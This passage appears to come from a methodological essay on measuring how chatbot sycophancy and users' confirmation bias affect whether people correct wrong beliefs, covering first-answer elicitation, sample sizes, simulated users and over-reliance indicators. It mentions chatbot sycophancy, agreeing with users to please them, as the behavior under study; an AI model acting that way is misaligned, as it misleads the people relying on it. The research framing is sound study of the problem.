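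Skipping the first answer can cause a different distortion. In the five studies of *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates were close to the advice than those of people who had made their own estimate first. *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, by Himmelstein and Budescu, examines how asking for a first answer affects belief change. A practical solution is to ask only a random half of participants for a first answer. The other half can't provide a correction rate, but comparing the two groups' final answers shows whether asking for a first answer changed them.

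Measuring how the biases interact takes far more people than measuring either one. Suppose that, among people who start out wrong, the correction rate is 60% with neither bias, 30% with sycophancy alone, 40% with confirmation bias alone and 20% with both. About 80 open-minded people would give an 80% chance of detecting that sycophancy lowers their correction rate by 30 points. Detecting that the drop is 10 points smaller among biased readers would take nearly 2,700 people, all of them wrong at the start. If half of all participants start out right, the experiment needs more than 5,000. Asking each person several questions would reduce this number, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

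Small studies of pairs are also likely to miss small effects. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the 0.4 points they observed. Researchers testing for an interaction would also have to choose a scale in advance, because they would find no interaction in the example above if they compared ratios.

Simulated users are poor substitutes for people, although they would make large samples cheap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rated the AI too favourably, and AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. Real users objected more often to a challenge from the chatbot than to an endorsement, but Huang's main simulated user did not. Telling it to react to the chatbot's agreement brought it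 closer to real users, but it may simply have been following the instruction. Simulated users are more suitable for testing which facts a model mentions than which ones a person would believe.

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no agreed answer, so nobody can calculate a correction rate for them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that it is impractical to design an outcome measure for every use, and looks for signs of over-reliance in people's behavior during the conversation. Such signs could help identify readers who accept everything, but they can't show whether accepting it was a mistake.

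Measuring the survival rate doesn't require a correct answer, so researchers could still do it for a question such as whether to ban single-use plastics. But someone would have to decide which facts belong in the file and how much weight each deserves, and supporters and opponents of a ban might not agree on either.
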